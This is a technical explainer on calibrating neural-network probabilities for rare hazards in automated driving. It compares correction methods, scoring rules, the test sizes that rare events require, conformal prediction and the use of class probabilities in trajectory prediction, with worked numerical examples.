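5. Apply the formula to every output on the road, and repeat the whole procedure whenever the network changes.

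In the common formulas below, p is the reported probability of a hazard, z is its log-odds, and S is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Method | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | S(z/T) | 1 | Logits uniformly too large or too small |
| Platt scaling | S(az + b) | 2 | The same, plus a wrong overall frequency |
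| Beta calibration | S(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 | The same, plus different errors near 0 and near 1 |
| Quadratic scaling | S(cz² + az + b) | 3 | The same as Platt scaling, plus errors that grow or shrink with z |

Temperature scaling reverses the first distortion exactly. Dividing the log-odds of −8.69 by a temperature of 2.5 gives −3.48, which is a probability of 3%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that we can get the same result without the logits by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Here, 0.00017 to the power 0.4 is about 0.031, 0.99983 to the power 0.4 is almost 1, and rescaling gives 3% and 97%. The correction has to come before any rounding, because if an earlier module has rounded 0.00017 to zero, every power of it is still zero and no temperature can recover the turn's probability.

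Mattei and Loureiro explain that minimizing the same penalty that made a network overconfident can also correct it, because a formula with one adjustable number is unlikely to memorize the held-out data, whereas a large network can memorize its training data. A fitted temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one below 1 indicates underconfidence.

On the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It also works on underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, and the older Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%.

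Temperature scaling can't undo the effect of extra hazards in the training data. A reported 50% has log-odds of zero, which stay zero when divided by any temperature, so a 50% that should be 0.9% remains 50%. Platt scaling can correct it with b = −4.7, the logarithm of 0.009. Estimating b requires held-out recordings that contain hazards at their natural frequency. If those recordings contain too few hazards, developers can add more, fit the formula, and then apply the frequency correction to the result.

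### Where a single temperature falls short

A temperature fitted to average log loss depends mostly on common cases. Suppose a hazard has a true probability of 0.1% and the network reports 0.01%. This tenfold error adds 0.0014 to the average log loss. Reporting 85% for an ordinary outcome with a true probability of 90% adds 0.011, almost eight times as much. When one temperature can't correct both errors, the fit will favour the ordinary outcome.

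For example, a network's logits might be 1.5 times too large in ordinary traffic and 2.5 times too large for turning cars. If ordinary traffic dominates the held-out data, the fitted temperature will be close to 1.5. For a turning car, that temperature would raise a reported probability of 0.017% to only 0.3% when the true probability is 3%. The expected calibration error (ECE) for top labels could still be very low.

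Mattei and Loureiro's analysis explains how this can happen. At the best temperature, the average log loss expected under the corrected network's own probabilities equals its average log loss on the recordings. Because this condition constrains only the average, overconfidence about turning cars can cancel underconfidence about parked ones.

A small set of held-out recordings can cause a worse failure. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the network's top label is right in every held-out case, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The fitted formula then gives the top label 100% and every other label 0%, which is a hard classification. This could easily happen with rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in 1,000 encounters on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 held-out encounters contain none.

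Mattei and Loureiro suggest two safeguards. Developers can forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction never makes the network more confident, or they can fit the temperature with a small allowance for outcomes that have not occurred. The second safeguard suits recent networks better, because networks such as ConvNeXt can be underconfident, and correcting that requires a temperature below 1.

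Temperature scaling is popular partly because it never changes the top label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants, only temperature scaling has this guarantee. The guarantee matters if the next module uses only the top label. A planner that uses the probabilities of all classes gains little from it and may need different corrections for pedestrians and trucks.

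More flexible formulas can still fail when conditions change. Hekler and colleagues fitted corrections on ordinary ImageNet pictures and applied them to pictures with added blur, noise, fog and other damage. With severe damage, every correction they tried made EVA's calibration worse. At the two highest levels of damage, temperature scaling increased its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. EVA was underconfident on undamaged pictures, and the damage alone brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, so a correction that raised its confidence made it overconfident. A car that uses a correction fitted in clear weather could have the same problem in a snowstorm. Developers can include snow in the held-out data or fit a separate correction for it, but both require enough recorded hazards in snow.

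### Structured matrix scaling

Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to several classes by letting each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. If a network often mistakes bicycles for motorcycles, a high score for "motorcycle" can then raise the corrected probability of "bicycle". But the method requires fitting K(K + 1) values for K classes, or 156 for the twelve labels in Autoware's list, so it easily overfits a small set of recordings. When Guo and colleagues used it on their 110-layer network, the ECE rose from 16.53% to 25.49%.

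Berta and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the answer is to restrain the flexible formula instead of abandoning it. They show that even for a simple classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions of different widths, the exact correction contains a squared term that neither temperature nor Platt scaling can provide. Their method, structured matrix scaling, leaves out squared terms when there are several classes, to limit the number of values. It works as follows:

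1. Apply temperature scaling, so that the later steps behave alike for overconfident and underconfident networks.
2. Start from a matrix that leaves the logits unchanged.
3. Adjust three groups of values: a scale for each class, a constant for each class, and the influence of each class on the others.
4. Penalize each group for moving away from its starting values. The penalty becomes weaker as the number of recordings grows and stronger as the number of values in the group grows.

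The result is close to ordinary temperature scaling when there are few recordings, but with many, the method can correct confusions between particular classes. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, it reduced the average log loss by 0.0210, compared with 0.0148 for a good version of temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without these penalties increased the loss by 0.0642.

### How the corrections compare in CalArena

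*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments that each pair a trained classifier with a dataset. Berta and colleagues fitted dozens of corrections on held-out predictions and measured the results on test data. They ranked the methods mainly by the improvement in Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Unlike the ECE, this score also penalizes a correction that makes dangerous and harmless cases harder to distinguish.

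Smooth correction formulas with a few adjustable numbers did best. For two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling applied to log-odds and beta calibration had the highest average rankings. Correction helped less on older classifiers for tabular data, where the best methods beat only about 60% of their competitors and using no correction beat about 50%. On images, where networks were less well calibrated to begin with, nearly every correction helped.

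Binning methods, which sort forecasts into groups and replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, did badly. They often improved the ECE, which is also calculated from groups, but made the forecasts worse by the Brier score. An example with small probabilities shows why. With ten groups of equal width, all forecasts from 0 to 10% fall into one group. Suppose that group contains 1,000 encounters with a true probability of 0.01% and ten with a true probability of 3%. The expected frequency for the whole group is 0.04%, so all 1,010 encounters get a corrected forecast of about that value. This is below break-even, so the car no longer slows for any of the ten dangerous encounters.

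Isotonic regression is a related method that chooses the groups automatically and keeps forecasts in order. If none of the lowest-scoring held-out cases was a hazard, it gives every similar future case a probability of exactly zero. For this reason, it ranked last on log loss in the 2025 experiments by Berta and colleagues.

For images with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods, whereas the uncorrected networks won fewer than 20%. Some of the wins were small. In the 2025 paper, structured matrix scaling improved the log loss of a 110-layer network on ten-class images by 0.155, compared with 0.149 for temperature scaling. For an older five-layer network, the improvements were further apart, at 0.080 and 0.023. Berta and colleagues could not run the method on ImageNet because 1,000 classes would require about a million values. The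 best method there was a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and equal probabilities for all classes. This would be risky for rare hazards, because any weight on the equal probabilities sets a minimum probability for every class, as label smoothing does.

CalArena and structured matrix scaling come from the same researchers, but they have published the data and code so that others can check the ranking. For automated driving, the choice of data is a more serious limitation. Only 41 of the experiments used images, including animals, house numbers, skin lesions and retinal scans. None of the benchmarks concerns driving or focuses on very rare events. Errors in very small probabilities also barely change the Brier score, so a method could rank first while badly understating a one-in-a-thousand hazard.

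For a single hazard, Platt scaling or beta calibration is a reasonable first choice, because each has few parameters to fit and can correct probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Structured matrix scaling is worth trying for a full list of object types. Fitting even two or three parameters requires examples of actual hazards. If hazards occur once per 1,000 encounters, a developer who wants 30 of them in the held-out data has to record about 30,000 encounters.

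## Testing whether a small probability is right

After correcting a network's output, a developer has to test the corrected output on recordings not used in the training or the correction. The usual measures work well for common outcomes, but a model can score nearly perfectly on them and still keep the car going when it should slow down.

### A dangerous model with an excellent score

Suppose 0.1% of oncoming cars turn across our car's path, and a model reports 0.001% for every oncoming car. Our car should slow, because the true probability is almost twice the break-even value in the turning example, but it doesn't, because the reported probability is about a fiftieth of that value.

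To calculate the ECE, we sort n forecasts into groups. If group m contains n_m forecasts, with an average forecast of f_m and an observed frequency of o_m, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|o_m - f_m|$$

All the forecasts here are identical, so they fall into one group, and the ECE is 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099, or about 0.1%. A model that always reported zero would also have an ECE of only 0.1%, because the average error can't exceed the frequency of the hazard when the forecasts are too low. Both figures are well below the 1.26% that Guo and colleagues reached with temperature scaling.

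The other two measures penalize each forecast separately. If the hazard has frequency π and the model always reports p, the average scores are

$$\text{Brier} = \pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\pi \ln p - (1-\pi)\ln(1-p)$$

The dangerous model's Brier score is 0.001 × 0.99999² plus a negligible amount for the cars that don't turn, which comes to 0.00099998. An accurate model, which outputs 0.1% every time, scores 0.000999. The log loss is 0.001 × 11.51 + 0.999 × 0.00001 = 0.01152 for the dangerous model and 0.001 × 6.91 + 0.999 × 0.0010005 = 0.00791 for the accurate one.

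| Measure | Accurate model | Dangerous model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.00099998 | 0.1% |
| Log loss | 0.00791 | 0.01152 | 46% |
| Expected cost of the car's decision | 1.1 units | 2.0 units | 82% |

The Brier score barely changes because its penalty for a single turn can't exceed 1, and both models' penalties are close to 1. The log-loss penalty for a turn rises from 6.9 to 11.5.

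When forecasts vary, the choice of groups can also hide errors. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of calibration on unbalanced data, uses ten groups of equal width, a common choice that puts forecasts of 0.001% and 5% in the same group. Huang and colleagues point out that many sets of forecasts have zero error under one grouping, but that this does not guarantee a small error under another.

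The ECE is also unreliable in small tests. *V-ECE* (2026) says that the grouped estimate is biased and tends to overstate the calibration error. For example, in tests of 1,000 encounters with a 0.1% hazard, the accurate model has an average ECE of 0.00074 even though it is perfectly calibrated, and the dangerous model has an average of about 0.00100. In the 37% of such tests that contain no turns, the accurate model's ECE is 0.001 and the dangerous model's is 0.00001, so the dangerous model looks a hundred times better.

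### The dispute over the Brier score and log loss

In CalArena, Berta and colleagues ranked corrections by Brier score because log loss is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to something that then happens. Lane adds that a single case can have a large effect on log loss, which could be a serious problem when some recorded labels are wrong.

Wrong labels are a practical concern in driving data. Suppose a model correctly gives a parked car a 0.00001% probability of turning, but a labelling error records a turn. The penalty is 16.1, about as much as the accurate model above accumulates over 2,000 average encounters. Developers can have people review the recordings with the largest penalties, which will include both labelling errors and real hazards that the model nearly ruled out.

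Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the Brier score. In one of his examples, an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400. In the turning example, the car should slow, and it would do so with a forecast of 1 in 400 but not with a forecast of zero.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this pattern is general. For any event with a true probability below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than a forecast of more than twice the true probability. They suggest that log loss may suit uses where overconfidence could put lives at risk, and the Brier score less dangerous ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends log loss for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely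 low ones, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) favors it where avoiding catastrophic false confidence matters most.

Both scores are proper, but they weight errors differently. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain this in terms of decision thresholds, such as the break-even probability. The Brier score averages the harm from wrong decisions evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The dangerous model causes wrong decisions only at thresholds between 0.001% and 0.1%, about a thousandth of that range. Log loss weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so the thresholds from 0.01% to 0.1% together count about as much as those from 0.1% to 1%.

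Flores and colleagues also suggest avoiding the dispute by averaging only over thresholds that someone might plausibly use. To calculate their bounded log loss, we move any forecast outside the chosen range to the nearest end of the range, calculate the log loss, and subtract the loss of a perfect forecaster whose forecasts we have limited to the same range. Dividing the result by the width of the range in log-odds gives the average, but doesn't affect comparisons between models.

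With thresholds from 0.005% to 5%, a range that covers most of the break-even values in the turning example, the dangerous model scores 42% worse than the accurate one. A model that always reports zero also scores 42% worse, rather than infinitely worse. The bounded Brier score still differs by only 0.9%, because most thresholds in this range are far above 0.1%.

The range of thresholds used for scoring can change which model ranks higher. In a test on breast-cancer risk, Flores and colleagues adjusted one model for a treatment threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had an ordinary log loss of 0.193, worse than the unadjusted model's 0.155. When the loss covered only the thresholds that doctors might use, from 1.66% to 3%, the adjusted model did better, with a loss of 0.0123 compared with 0.0153.

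If a developer knows the break-even probability exactly, a score for that one threshold is enough. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes one that measures the loss from acting on the forecasts at a given threshold. It can't distinguish two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so it is a poor guide when the break-even probability changes with speed and road surface. For rare hazards, the main score should be ordinary or bounded log loss, along with a separate count of the times the model assigned zero probability to an event that happened. The Brier score is too insensitive to use for deciding whether such a model is safe.

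### How many encounters a test needs

No score can make up for having too few hazards in the test data. To check whether the car is right to carry on when the model reports a very low probability of a turn, a developer has to show that the actual probability of a turn in these encounters is below the break-even value of 1/1900.

The best possible result is that no car turns. If the true probability were p, the chance of this in N independent encounters would be (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). To bring that chance down to α, we need

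$$N \geq \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}$$

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive this formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is about 3.0, so the developer needs about 5,700 encounters without a turn. For 99% confidence, the developer needs about 8,750. If one car turns, the developer needs about 9,000 encounters for 95% confidence.

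A safe model can easily fail this test. If the true frequency is 0.04%, slightly below break-even, the chance of seeing no turns in 5,700 encounters is only about 10%. If it is 0.005%, the chance is 75%.

Estimating the frequency takes much more data than putting a limit on it. The standard error, as a fraction of p, is the square root of (1 − p)/(Np). Reducing it to 20% at the break-even probability takes about 47,000 encounters, including about 25 turns. The 95% interval still runs from roughly 0.034% to 0.078%.

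Comparing two models is also difficult. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cases, with one model giving every case a probability of 0.1% and the other giving a third of that. Using exact 95% intervals, they could prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If the true probability is 0.1%, more than 12 events occur only about a fifth of the time. A developer would therefore usually miss a threefold error, whichever proper score they used.

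These numbers are still small compared with those needed to test safety directly. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that proving a perception system safe enough, judged by fatal accidents in Germany, would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost over €1 trillion. Testing predicted turns is far cheaper, partly because the rest of the recording usually shows whether the car turned, so nobody has to label it by hand.

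Redundant sensors could reduce the testing needed, but developers would first have to measure how correlated the sensors' errors are. If two detectors each miss one object in 44 and their errors are independent, both miss about one object in 1,900, and a developer could check this by testing each detector on a few hundred objects. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of close to 0.6 between the errors of even their most dissimilar image classifiers. With that correlation, both detectors would miss about one object in 72. The experiments used small images, such as handwritten characters, so the correlation in driving may be different.

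### Why video frames are not independent cases

A four-second encounter with an oncoming car, recorded at ten frames per second, produces 40 images but only one outcome, which is whether the car turns. If the model gets this wrong in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

Counting frames instead of encounters can therefore mislead a developer. At 40 frames per encounter, a test with 5,700 frames and no turns contains only about 142 encounters. The upper limit on the probability of a turn is then 2.1%, or 40 times the break-even value, even though the number of frames seems to meet the target above.

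The same problem affects any series in which each measurement resembles the one before. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid simulations, warns that treating such measurements as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames become roughly independent after the car has driven 1 to 10 metres, which they call an ad hoc assumption. That assumption would not suit an encounter in which our car drives 40 metres towards the same oncoming vehicle.

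The simplest solution is to take one forecast from each encounter, at a moment chosen in advance, such as three seconds before the paths would cross. Encounters can also resemble one another when they come from the same junction or the same rainy afternoon. Developers can allow for this with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole drives at random from the test data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the results vary. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) used 1,000 such draws, made from blocks of consecutive forecasts, to put 95% bands on the calibration of weather forecasts.

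The bootstrap fails when the test contains no hazards, because every resample will also contain none and the interval will shrink to zero. In that case, developers should use the formula for zero events, counting drives instead of encounters if encounters within a drive are strongly related.

### Grouping forecasts on a logarithmic scale

A useful test compares forecasts with outcomes separately for very small, small and moderate probabilities:

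1. Take one forecast per encounter from drives that the developer has not used for training or correction.
2. Group the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so that each group covers, for example, a tenfold range.
3. Compare the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency.
4. Calculate an exact interval for that frequency. Serafini and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly, because the usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable near zero.
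5. Repeat the comparison for different types of road user, distances and weather conditions.

The following results are invented, but they illustrate what such a test can reveal.

| Forecast | Encounters | Average forecast | Expected turns | Observed turns | 95% interval for the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.004% | 4 | 31 | 0.021% to 0.044% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.03% | 6 | 14 | 0.038% to 0.117% |
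| 0.1% to 1% | 5,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 18 | 0.21% to 0.57% |
| 1% to 10% | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 29 | 2.0% to 4.1% |

Ten groups of equal width would put all 126,000 encounters in one group and give an ECE of 0.0003. The table shows that the model understates the lowest probabilities nearly eightfold. This error alone wouldn't change the car's decision, because even the upper end of the interval, 0.044%, is below break-even. The second group is more worrying because the car would carry on at the average forecast of 0.03%, but the observed frequency of 0.07% is above break-even. The interval for this group includes values on both sides of break-even, so the developer needs more data.

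A developer can also use these results to find the reported probability at which the car should act. If the developer interpolates between the first two groups on a logarithmic scale, the actual frequency reaches break-even when the model reports about 0.015%. Until the developer corrects the model, the car should slow at a reported 0.015% instead of 0.05%.

Some forecasters group by count instead. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) merges narrow groups until each holds a similar number of forecasts, but limits each merged group to a width of 10 percentage points. Most of its storm probabilities are close to zero, so equal counts alone would put the few high ones into one very wide group. At the low end, a single narrow group covers everything up to 0.5%, almost ten times the break-even value here. Whatever method developers use, they should put a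 boundary near the probability at which the car changes its behaviour.

The tests by type, distance and weather are necessary because errors in different groups can cancel, as Lane warns. If a model reports 0.1% for all road users, but the true figure is 0.19% for cyclists and 0.01% for trucks, the model will appear perfectly calibrated in a test on equal numbers of both. Distance and weather need separate tests because a distant car returns fewer lidar points and rain degrades camera images.

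Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five types of road user, four distances and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, which would need 342,000 encounters at 5,700 each. With 95% intervals, about three of the 60 would appear wrong by chance even if the model were perfectly calibrated. It is more realistic to test type, distance and weather separately, since the same encounter can count in all three tests. Particular combinations, such as distant cyclists in rain, can be added when there is reason to suspect that the model's probabilities are wrong for them.

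### Adding rare cases and correcting for them

Developers can reduce the amount of driving required by deliberately including more dangerous encounters, from recordings or simulation. They then have to give each encounter a weight to restore its natural frequency. This method is called importance sampling. If encounter i has a natural probability of π_i and the developer selects it with probability π′_i, the estimated frequency of turns is

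$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}\, y_i$$

where y_i is 1 if the car turned and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose that 1% of oncoming cars approach suspiciously, for instance by slowing near the turning lane, and 4% of these turn. Of the other 99%, only one in 100,000 turns, so the overall frequency is about 0.041%. The developer builds a test set of 10,000 encounters, half of them suspicious. To restore the real proportions, each suspicious encounter gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The test set should contain about 200 turns, compared with about four in 10,000 randomly sampled encounters. The weighted estimate of the overall frequency has a standard error of about 13% of the true value. Random sampling would need about 150,000 encounters to reach the same precision.

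The same weights apply to the other measures. For log loss, we multiply each penalty by its weight before averaging. For a comparison by groups, *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (2023) gives formulas that use weighted averages of the forecasts and outcomes in each group. About 2% of the cars in the test set turn, so without the weights, a model that reported 0.041% for every car would appear to understate the risk almost fiftyfold, even though it was calibrated on the road.

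Importance sampling works badly when hazards occur where the developer didn't expect them. In this example, an unannounced turn by an ordinary car counts 99 times as much as a turn by a suspicious one. About 95% of such test sets would contain no unannounced turns. In most of the rest, a single unannounced turn would raise the estimated frequency by about half. If unannounced turns were more common than the developer believed, the test could easily miss them and still produce a small standard error. Simulation is also limited because programmers determine how often and in what ways the simulated drivers turn.

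Importance sampling may find no examples of an extremely rare event and therefore estimate its probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They report that importance sampling often failed to find inputs that produced the rarest outputs, which led to zero estimates.

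Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common steps. In a driving simulation, a developer could first estimate how often two cars come within 5 metres, then how often those cases lead to a gap of less than 1 metre, and then how often those lead to a collision. If the estimates were 10%, 10% and 5%, the collision probability would be their product, 0.05%. At each step, the simulator would keep the most dangerous runs, make varied copies of them, and continue.

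When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's version had lower errors than the strongest existing method on two of three small language models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss, a standard measure that penalizes underestimates more, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose a modified version that stays finite. The modified loss compares each estimate with a known true probability, so it suits simulations, where developers can calculate that probability, better than road recordings. The language-model results don't show how well the technique would work in traffic.

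### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty by returning a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, use a common version:

1. Choose a target, such as 90%.
2. Run the model on held-out cases. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a high score means a bad forecast.
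3. Sort the scores and find a threshold that at least 90% of them don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of cases. With 999 cases, this is the 900th score from the bottom.
4. For each new case, return every label whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same conditions as the held-out ones.

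But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In the turning example, the model gives 97% to "straight on" and 3% to "turns", so the set contains only "straight on". The planner then receives the same information as it would from an argmax. If a hazard occurs in 0.1% of cases, sets that never include it can still contain the true outcome 99.9% of the time.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov measured this problem in software that screens possible drugs. In one dataset of 2,039 compounds, 77% could pass from the blood into the brain and 23% could not. With a 90% target, the sets contained the right label for 90.2% of compounds overall, but for 98.1% of the common class and only 64.8% of the rare one. In a toxicity dataset where the rare class made up 8% of the compounds, the sets contained the right label for 4.2% of that class.

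If overall coverage equals the target, the rare class's shortfall equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of the common class's size to the rare class's. In the first dataset, the surplus was 8.1 percentage points and the ratio was 3.26, so the expected shortfall was about 26 points, close to the measured 25. For a hazard in 0.1% of encounters, the ratio is 999, so a surplus of 0.09 points in ordinary encounters would reduce the hazard's coverage from 90% to zero.

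Calculating a separate threshold for each class, using only held-out cases from that class, corrects the shortfall. In the first dataset, this raised coverage of the rare class to 90.3% and reduced coverage of the common class to 89.6%. The average set grew from 1.05 labels to 1.26. For the toxicity data, coverage of the rare class rose to 94.6%, but the average set contained 1.75 of the two possible labels, so most sets no longer ruled anything out. A car relying on such sets would have to prepare for a turn in most encounters. The study tested only a 90% target and used no driving data, but the arithmetic behind the shortfall applies to any rare class.

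A stricter target requires many more examples of the hazard. For a target of 1 − α and n held-out cases, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which can't exceed n. A target of 99.95% therefore needs at least 1,999 cases of each class. With fewer cases of a class, the guarantee holds only if every set includes that label. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 1,999 examples takes about two million encounters. The threshold is then the highest of the 1,999 scores, so one mislabelled turn could put "turns" in almost every set.

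A 99% target for the hazard class needs only 99 examples of turns, which take about 100,000 encounters to collect if 0.1% of cars turn. If the sets leave out 1% of turns, the automated car meets an unlisted turn in 0.001% of encounters, well below break-even. But a set that includes "turns" doesn't show whether the probability of a turn is 0.1% or 40%, and how hard the car should brake depends on that probability.

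## Passing probabilities on to trajectory prediction

A classifier estimates how likely an object is to be a pedestrian, but a planner needs to know how likely the object is to enter the car's path. The prediction module has to get from one to the other. Because an object belongs to exactly one class, it can add up the risk from each:

$$P(\text{conflict}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{conflict}\mid c)$$

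P(c) is the probability of class c, and P(conflict | c) is the chance that an object of that class enters the car's path.

### The sum over classes

Suppose the car detects an unclear shape at the kerb. The classifier gives 90% to a static object, such as a bin, 7% to a bicycle and 3% to a pedestrian. Their chances of entering the car's path are 0, 5% and 40%. The total is

$$0.90 \times 0 + 0.07 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 0.4 = 0.0155$$

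or 1.55%. If prediction receives only the top label, "static", the answer is zero. If a conflict here has the same consequences as the turn in the earlier example, 1.55% is 29 times the break-even probability and the car should slow.

"Pedestrian" has the lowest probability of the three classes but contributes 77% of the risk. Passing on only the top two labels would give a risk of about 0.35%, which still justifies slowing but is less than a quarter of the risk calculated from all three.

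Both factors in each product should reflect the same evidence. Suppose the shape now appears to move by a metre. Tracking noise might cause this for 1% of static objects, whereas half of all bicycles and pedestrians at a kerb might really move that far. Multiplying each class probability by the matching figure and rescaling gives 15% for static, 59% for bicycle and 25% for pedestrian. The chance of a conflict rises to 13%, even though the conflict chance for each class is unchanged. But if the classifier had already used the movement, this update would count it twice.

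The sum also depends on how accurate its conflict probabilities are. With prediction rules like those in Uber's test car, every term could be zero.

### How HAICU works

HAICU, the predictor that Ivanovic and colleagues built to use the whole list of class probabilities, works as follows:

1. At each time step, it joins an object's class probabilities to its position, velocity and acceleration.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, condenses up to two seconds of this history into 32 numbers. A smaller network does the same for the combined states and class probabilities of nearby objects.
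3. From these numbers, HAICU computes a probability for each of 25 values of a latent variable, z. Nobody labels this variable in the training data. During training, its values come to stand for different behaviours, such as stopping or turning.
4. For each value of z, another network outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the object's velocity at each future step. Adding up the velocities gives a distribution over positions.
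5. HAICU weights the 25 results by the probabilities of z, which produces a mixture of Gaussians.

If x is the observed motion, c the class probabilities and y the future path, the output is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{z=1}^{25} p(z \mid x, c)\; p(y \mid x, z, c)$$

A mixture can have separate peaks, for example one for a pedestrian waiting and another for the same pedestrian crossing. A single Gaussian would have to cover both with one broad peak between them.

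HAICU learns from recorded paths how an object's future path depends on the whole list of class probabilities, rather than calculating the sum over classes. It can therefore, in principle, compensate for a classifier that makes consistent errors. If objects with a 30% pedestrian score behave like pedestrians only 5% of the time, the training data will reflect that. The drawback is that developers who replace or recalibrate the classifier should retrain the predictor too.

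Ivanovic and colleagues also changed the class probabilities by hand to see how HAICU's predictions responded. When they set the pedestrian probability to 1 for every object, HAICU predicted walking speeds even for cars. When they gradually moved one car's probabilities towards an even split between all classes, the car's predicted positions spread out smoothly. An auditor can use the same test to check whether a predictor responds to small class probabilities at all.

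### Results on the PUP and Lyft data

Ivanovic and colleagues compared HAICU with Trajectron++, an existing predictor that has separate components for each class, and with a version that has one output per class. That version weights its outputs by the class probabilities, so it is the closest to the sum above. They also tested HAICU with only the top label as input. The table gives the average error of the most likely path over three seconds and the log loss for the path the object actually took. Lower is better for both. The log loss can be negative because it uses probability densities.

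| Predictor | PUP error | PUP log loss | Lyft error | Lyft log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.75 m | 0.04 | 0.47 m | −1.06 |
| One output per class | 0.84 m | 0.18 | 0.45 m | −1.15 |
| HAICU, top label only | 0.69 m | −0.23 | 0.44 m | −1.36 |
| HAICU, all class probabilities | 0.65 m | −0.35 | 0.43 m | −1.35 |

As expected, the two versions of HAICU perform alike on the Lyft data. Lyft's class probabilities are almost all 0 or 1, so the full list contains almost the same information as the top label, and the sum over classes usually has only one nonzero term. Both versions still beat Trajectron++, which suggests that sharing one network between all classes helps for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

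On PUP, where the classifier was much less certain, the evidence for using the full list looks much weaker in the results for each class than in the overall results. Overall, the full list appears to cut the error by 6%, and Ivanovic and colleagues report that the improvement in log loss is statistically significant. But the overall figures match an unweighted average over six classes, in which "unknown" objects count as much as cars, although they make up 0.1% of the data and cars 82%. Over the five known classes, the average error is 0.61 m with the full list and 0.59 m with the top label. For pedestrians it is 0.62 m and 0.58 m, and Trajectron++ does better than either, at 0.50 m.

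The overall gain therefore comes from the unknown objects. PUP contains only about 200 of these, so the 15% of scenes that Ivanovic and colleagues kept for testing would contain about 30. The classifier was nearly certain that these objects were "unknown", with an average entropy of 0.05, so the full list of probabilities added almost no information beyond the top label. Weighting each class by its number of objects gives errors of about 0.58 m and 0.59 m.

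The version with one output per class did worse than Trajectron++ on PUP, though it uses the same formula as the kerb example. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which all the outputs were fitted to the same recorded path. The output for pedestrians was therefore also trained on cars that the classifier had given some probability of being pedestrians. Developers could avoid this by training each output only on objects whose true class is known, and using the class probabilities only when the vehicle is driving.

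The arithmetic therefore supports passing on class probabilities more strongly than these results do. A better estimate for one ambiguous shape at the kerb would barely change an average over ordinary objects, and only a test with a planner can measure the effect on driving.

### Uncertain intentions

The same calculation applies to a driver's intentions. If a driver in the next lane has a 4% chance of changing lanes, and 30% of such changes would cut into the automated car's path, the chance of a conflict is 1.2%. The system should update the probability of each intention as evidence arrives.

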